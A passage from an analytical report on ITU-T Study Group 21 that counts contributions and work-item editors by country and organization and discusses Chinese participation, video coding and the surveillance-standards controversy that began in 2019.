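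The focus group's second meeting, in Geneva on 11 July 2026, had 139 participants from 20 countries. The group established 22 work items and planned 22 online meetings before the next full session. The topics include household robots, logistics, manufacturing and human-centred validation, and some are as specific as removing foreign objects from gas-insulated electrical switchgear. The power grid is prominent, as it is in Q5/21.

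The People's Government of Binjiang District was due to host the third meeting in Hangzhou, China, on 13–16 October 2026, just before the video coding experts met there. A Question, most likely Q5/21, will still need to adopt any work the focus group completes before it can become a standard.

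## What counts of documents and outside reports show

ITU lists the contributions to each SG21 meeting, along with the members that submitted them and the Question each contribution concerns. It also names the editors of each new work item. These records show who supplies the work more directly than the lists of officers do.

### Who submits contributions

ITU lists 237 contributions for the January 2025 meeting (ITU, 2025), 280 for October 2025 (ITU, 2025) and 276 for July 2026 (ITU, 2026). ITU's report to TSAG gives 232 for the January meeting. Withdrawn documents, which stay on the list, probably explain the difference.

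The table below covers the 50 highest-numbered entries for each of the three meetings, or 150 of 793 entries. Members had withdrawn six of the 150, which leaves 144. A contribution counts as Chinese if at least one of its sources is a Chinese organization.

| Question | January 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 | With a Chinese source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5: AI-enabled multimedia | 13 | 5 | 11 | 24 of 29 | Brazil 3, Korea 1, InterDigital 1 |
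| Q2: Digital health | 9 | 10 | 3 | 4 of 22 | University of Tokyo 15, Mozambique 2, WHO 1 |
| Q10: Vehicles | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 of 12 | Korea 3, Russia 3, Japan 1 |
| Q7: Intelligent visual systems | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 of 12 | None |
| Q6: Video, image and audio coding | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 of 17 | Dolby, Fraunhofer and Philips |

(The University of Tokyo shared one of its 15 contributions with WHO and another with Keio University. The Japanese contribution to Q10/21 was also addressed to two other Questions.)

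The sample is not random, and members often submit documents in batches, so a slightly different cut-off could change the figures a lot. In January 2025, for example, eight consecutive entries came from the University of Tokyo, five of them for digital health. The July 2026 entries for Q10/21 include no Chinese contributions, yet Chinese editors lead all six work items that the Question started at that meeting. The table therefore cannot show how countries or companies rank in digital health or vehicles.

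The result for Q5/21 is more consistent, with most entries at each of the three meetings coming from Chinese organizations. These include the three state telecom operators (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom), the electricity company State Grid, several research institutes, and the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu. InterDigital, which develops wireless and video technology, is the only American company listed in the 29 Q5/21 entries. It commented on another member's draft rather than submitting a proposal of its own.

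Counting by organization is harder because names change. China's industry ministry, MIIT, is a source of 14 of the January 2025 entries, and its research institute, CAICT, is a source of none. In the two later samples, CAICT is a source of 12 entries and MIIT of none. One vehicle project, F.CAV-MIFS, came from MIIT, the carmaker Changan and Tsinghua University in January, and from CAICT, Changan and Tsinghua in October. CAICT seems to have begun submitting documents under its own name, so the change in counts probably does not mean that the ministry withdrew and the institute replaced it.

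Huawei, the chair's employer, is a source of two of the 144 entries. This is weak evidence about the full lists, but it does not support the idea that Huawei writes most of the group's proposals.

### What happens to them

Members can submit many contributions without producing many standards. Alibaba, Baidu, China Unicom and ZTE made three contributions for one standard, on AI-based media processing. They submitted the draft for consent at all three meetings, the second and third times with revisions in response to comments, and SG21 consented it in July 2026. Members can also split updates to one draft across several documents. In January 2025 the Korean institute ETRI sent one document on clause 6 of a draft and another on clauses 7 and 8.

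Contributions do not always lead to a standard. China Mobile and China Telecom proposed new text for F.AIGC-text, the planned standard on AI-generated text, for the July 2026 meeting, but SG21 dropped the project at that meeting. CAICT and a Nanjing research institute proposed a standard on the memory of AI agents, but it does not appear among the new work items. *Framework and Requirements for AI-enabled 3D spatial representation of multimedia data application* (ITU, 2026), CAICT's proposal on 3D data, does not appear there either, at least not under that name. SG21 may have merged or renamed these proposals, or asked for more work.

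Brazil did better with fewer documents. Of its government's three Q5/21 contributions in the July sample, SG21 agreed one, on mitigating misinformation, as a technical report. The other two led to new work items on trustworthy multimedia in public digital services and AI systems for fighting forest fires. Three documents are too few to calculate a success rate, but they show that a member with modest resources can get projects into the main AI Question.

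The documents also differ greatly in how much they propose to change. In September 2025, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, CAICT and others submitted a proposal that ITU (2025) lists as "Strategic Realignment of ITU-T SG21 for Future-Ready Impact". It counts as one contribution, as does an edit to a single clause.

The lists also leave out the documents of smaller meetings. For the working-party sessions of March 2026, ITU (2026) lists four contributions, three of them withdrawn, although the sessions approved the next step for several drafts. Experts had already revised those drafts in their Questions' own meetings, which have separate document series. Attendance is also much narrower at working-party meetings. ITU's *Executive summary 2025 07 Geneva* (2025) reports 68 participants from 11 countries at those of July 2025, about a seventh of the attendance at the full meeting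 that January.

### Who edits the new work items

Unlike the samples of contributions, the list of editors is complete for one meeting. In its July 2026 summary, ITU names the editors of all 63 new work items. The next table assigns each item to the home country of the first-named editor's organization. Where ITU gives no organization, the editor's email address usually identifies it.

| Question | New work items | Chinese first editor | Others |
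|---|---|---|---|
| Q5: AI-enabled multimedia | 10 | 8 | Brazil 2 |
| Q2: Digital health | 6 | 3 | Korea 2, WHO 1 |
| Q10: Vehicles | 6 | 6 | None |
| Q7: Intelligent visual systems | 7 | 7 | None |
| Q6: Video, image and audio coding | 5 | 0 | United States 3, Germany 2 |
| All other Questions | 29 | 20 | Korea 6, Türkiye 2, Russia 1 |
| Total | 63 | 44 | 19 |

Chinese organizations lead 44 of the 63 items, or 70 per cent. Korea comes second with eight. Three of the 44, all in the Question on distributed ledgers, are less certain because only a telephone country code identifies their first-named editors as Chinese.

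Chinese organizations supply well over half of the editors' teams for new projects under either a looser or a stricter counting rule. The total would rise to at least 46 if one Chinese editor in any position were enough, and fall to about 39 if every named editor had to be Chinese.

CAICT has the most first-named editors, with eight. China Unicom has six, State Grid has four, and China Telecom, China Mobile, Changan and ETRI have three each. Huawei has only one, through its chip subsidiary HiSilicon.

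This rule understates CAICT's role, however. CAICT staff are among the editors of at least 23 items, including all eight Chinese-led items in Q5/21 and five of the six in Q10/21. In the vehicle Question, a company such as Changan, Alibaba or the mobile-mast operator China Tower usually provides the first editor and CAICT provides another. CAICT seems to help Chinese companies bring projects to ITU, as well as bringing its own.

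CAICT sometimes starts a work item without a partner. On 22 June 2026, it alone submitted the proposal *Technical requirements of intelligent operation and maintenance tools for multimedia applications* (ITU, 2026). By the end of the July meeting, the proposal was a Q5/21 work item with three editors, all from CAICT. Under the revision of Recommendation A.1 now before ITU's members, a proposal like this would need the support of at least one other member.

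The alternative that China Telecom and MIIT opposed, a requirement for support from two countries, would have affected many more projects, since only five of the 44 Chinese-led items clearly have an editor from outside China. But a Chinese proposer might easily find a foreign supporter who did not want to edit.

The count covers a single meeting and only new projects, and an editor drafts the text without controlling what goes into it.

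### Why video coding looks so different

Counting every work item equally distorts the figures for Q6/21 most, because its five new items are a small part of what its experts do. JVET, the joint video team, receives approximately 200 technical contributions per meeting, according to ITU, not counting reports and cross-checks. That is nearly as many as all of SG21 received in January 2025, and JVET counts them separately.

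The largest project in the field, a successor to the current Versatile Video Coding standard, is not on the July list of new work items. It therefore adds nothing to the editor count, while a framework for inspecting petrochemical plants adds one. JVET was about to issue a call for technology that would clearly outperform the current standard, and it plans to evaluate the submissions in January 2027. A successor would matter to makers of phones, televisions and streaming software around the world.

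The organizations also differ. The editors of the five Q6/21 items include people from Fraunhofer, Dolby, Intel and Apple. All 17 sampled contributions came from Fraunhofer, Dolby or Philips, and nearly all concern one standard, T.261, for compressing biomedical signals such as heart recordings. In one contribution, Fraunhofer tested whether a program could still classify diagnoses correctly from the compressed data. This kind of work takes far more effort than adding a paragraph to a requirements document.

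Chinese companies also work on video coding. Tencent and Alibaba gave a demonstration at the January 2025 workshop on future video standards, and the list of editors for five work items is weak evidence of who writes JVET's 200 documents.

### Surveillance standards and the 2019 investigation

Chinese participation is most complete in Q7/21, on intelligent visual systems, which was Q12/16 before the merger. All 12 contributions in the samples have Chinese sources, and China Telecom is a source of 10 of them. Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, who co-chairs Working Party 3, is an editor of five of the seven new work items.

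Outside interest in this work goes back to December 2019, when the Financial Times published *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Using leaked documents, the newspaper reported that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. It reported that the companies wanted to open new markets in developing countries.

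The importance of these standards depended on how they were used after approval. Experts cited by the Financial Times said governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online, said African states tended to go along with proposals from China and ITU because they lacked the resources to write their own standards. These are informed judgements about how countries behave, but they do not show that a particular facial recognition standard became law or changed what a government bought.

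Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, criticized the near absence of expertise in human rights, consumer protection and data protection in ITU's work. The Daily Wire repeated her remarks. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported campaigners' fears for civil liberties. Both outlets were retelling the original investigation, so their coverage does not independently confirm it.

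The recent lists give some support to Ansari's criticism. None of the sampled Q7/21 contributions came from a human rights or consumer group. But non-profit organizations can take part in SG21, and one, G3ict, submitted eight of the sampled contributions for October 2025, all about accessibility for people with disabilities.

Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* urged caution about blaming the standards themselves. A standard can explain how to encode an MP3 file so that it plays on any device, but it does not decide what the file may contain. Similarly, a standard that lets cameras from different makers work together could be used to search for a missing person or to surveil China's Uighur minority. Axios still expected China to use the standards to claim a UN seal of approval for its products.

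That distinction is useful but too simple, because the designers of a surveillance architecture choose which data the system stores and which functions it must have. These choices affect what an operator can easily do with it. A standard could also require safeguards such as access controls or limits on storage. Whether the 2019 proposals did so has to be checked in their texts and can't be inferred from the companies' nationality.

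It is unclear what became of those drafts, or how ITU and the companies answered the criticism. None of the drafts SG21 finished in January 2025 or July 2026 has facial recognition in its title. Four of the five that Q7/21 finished in July 2026 concern solar farms, substations, underground cable channels or the smart grid. The fifth is about digital twins (virtual models) for video surveillance systems.

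SG21 still works on surveillance standards, however. According to ITU records, it consented two Q7/21 drafts on video surveillance in January 2025, one on helping AI models work in new settings and the other on cloud platforms. In July 2026 Dahua became the lead editor of two new projects, one on running foundation models inside surveillance devices and the other on cooperation between AI agents in surveillance systems. China Telecom leads a third, on visual agents. Two of the three companies named in 2019 are therefore still writing ITU surveillance standards, which now involve much more capable AI. A standard for a general system of this kind could cover facial recognition without mentioning it in its title.

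### Explanations for the pattern

The most common explanation in 2019 was commercial. Segal (2019), in the Council on Foreign Relations summary *Cyber Week Review*, linked the proposals to the companies' search for new markets and noted that the United States had blacklisted both ZTE and Dahua. Axios reported that China tries to make international standards match how its products already work, which saves its companies the cost of redesigning them. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute added that China offered poorer countries equipment and funding on condition that they used its standards.

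This fits equipment makers better than it fits some other participants. State Grid and PetroChina, whose research arm leads the project on petrochemical plants, mainly buy and operate inspection systems. An international standard may help them set common requirements for suppliers, but it would not obviously help them win customers abroad.

Government policy and professional recognition probably matter too. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that China was working on a plan, China Standards 2035, to take a larger part in global standardization, and that the plan had a section on AI. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes guidelines for a national system of AI standards, which five Chinese state bodies issued in July 2020 and which covered facial, gesture and voice interaction, among other subjects. MIIT, one of the five, later submitted many of the January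 2025 contributions to SG21, so the same ministry was promoting AI standards at home and at ITU.

When ITU published two standards from outside SG21, on the durability of batteries and mobile devices, CAICT announced them as "another key breakthrough" for China. An institute that gets credit for publishing international standards has a reason to start many of them, whether or not manufacturers are waiting for them. This is only one example, though, and it doesn't show how CAICT rewards its staff or chooses its projects.

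The other half of the explanation is that some companies stay away. The Financial Times argued that Europe and North America have their own standards bodies, naming the IETF, IEEE and 3GPP, and that companies from elsewhere tend to drive the work at ITU. "Their own" is an exaggeration, since all three have members from around the world and a Chinese standards association is one of 3GPP's organizational partners. But the basic point is plausible, because a company that can set a technical rule in a body its engineers already attend has little reason to repeat the work at ITU.

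Q6/21, on video coding, shows that Western companies take part in ITU work when they need the result. Video chip makers and video services have to follow the same coding standard, which ITU-T helps write. Companies have much less reason to work on a general framework such as F.748.93, on AI agents.
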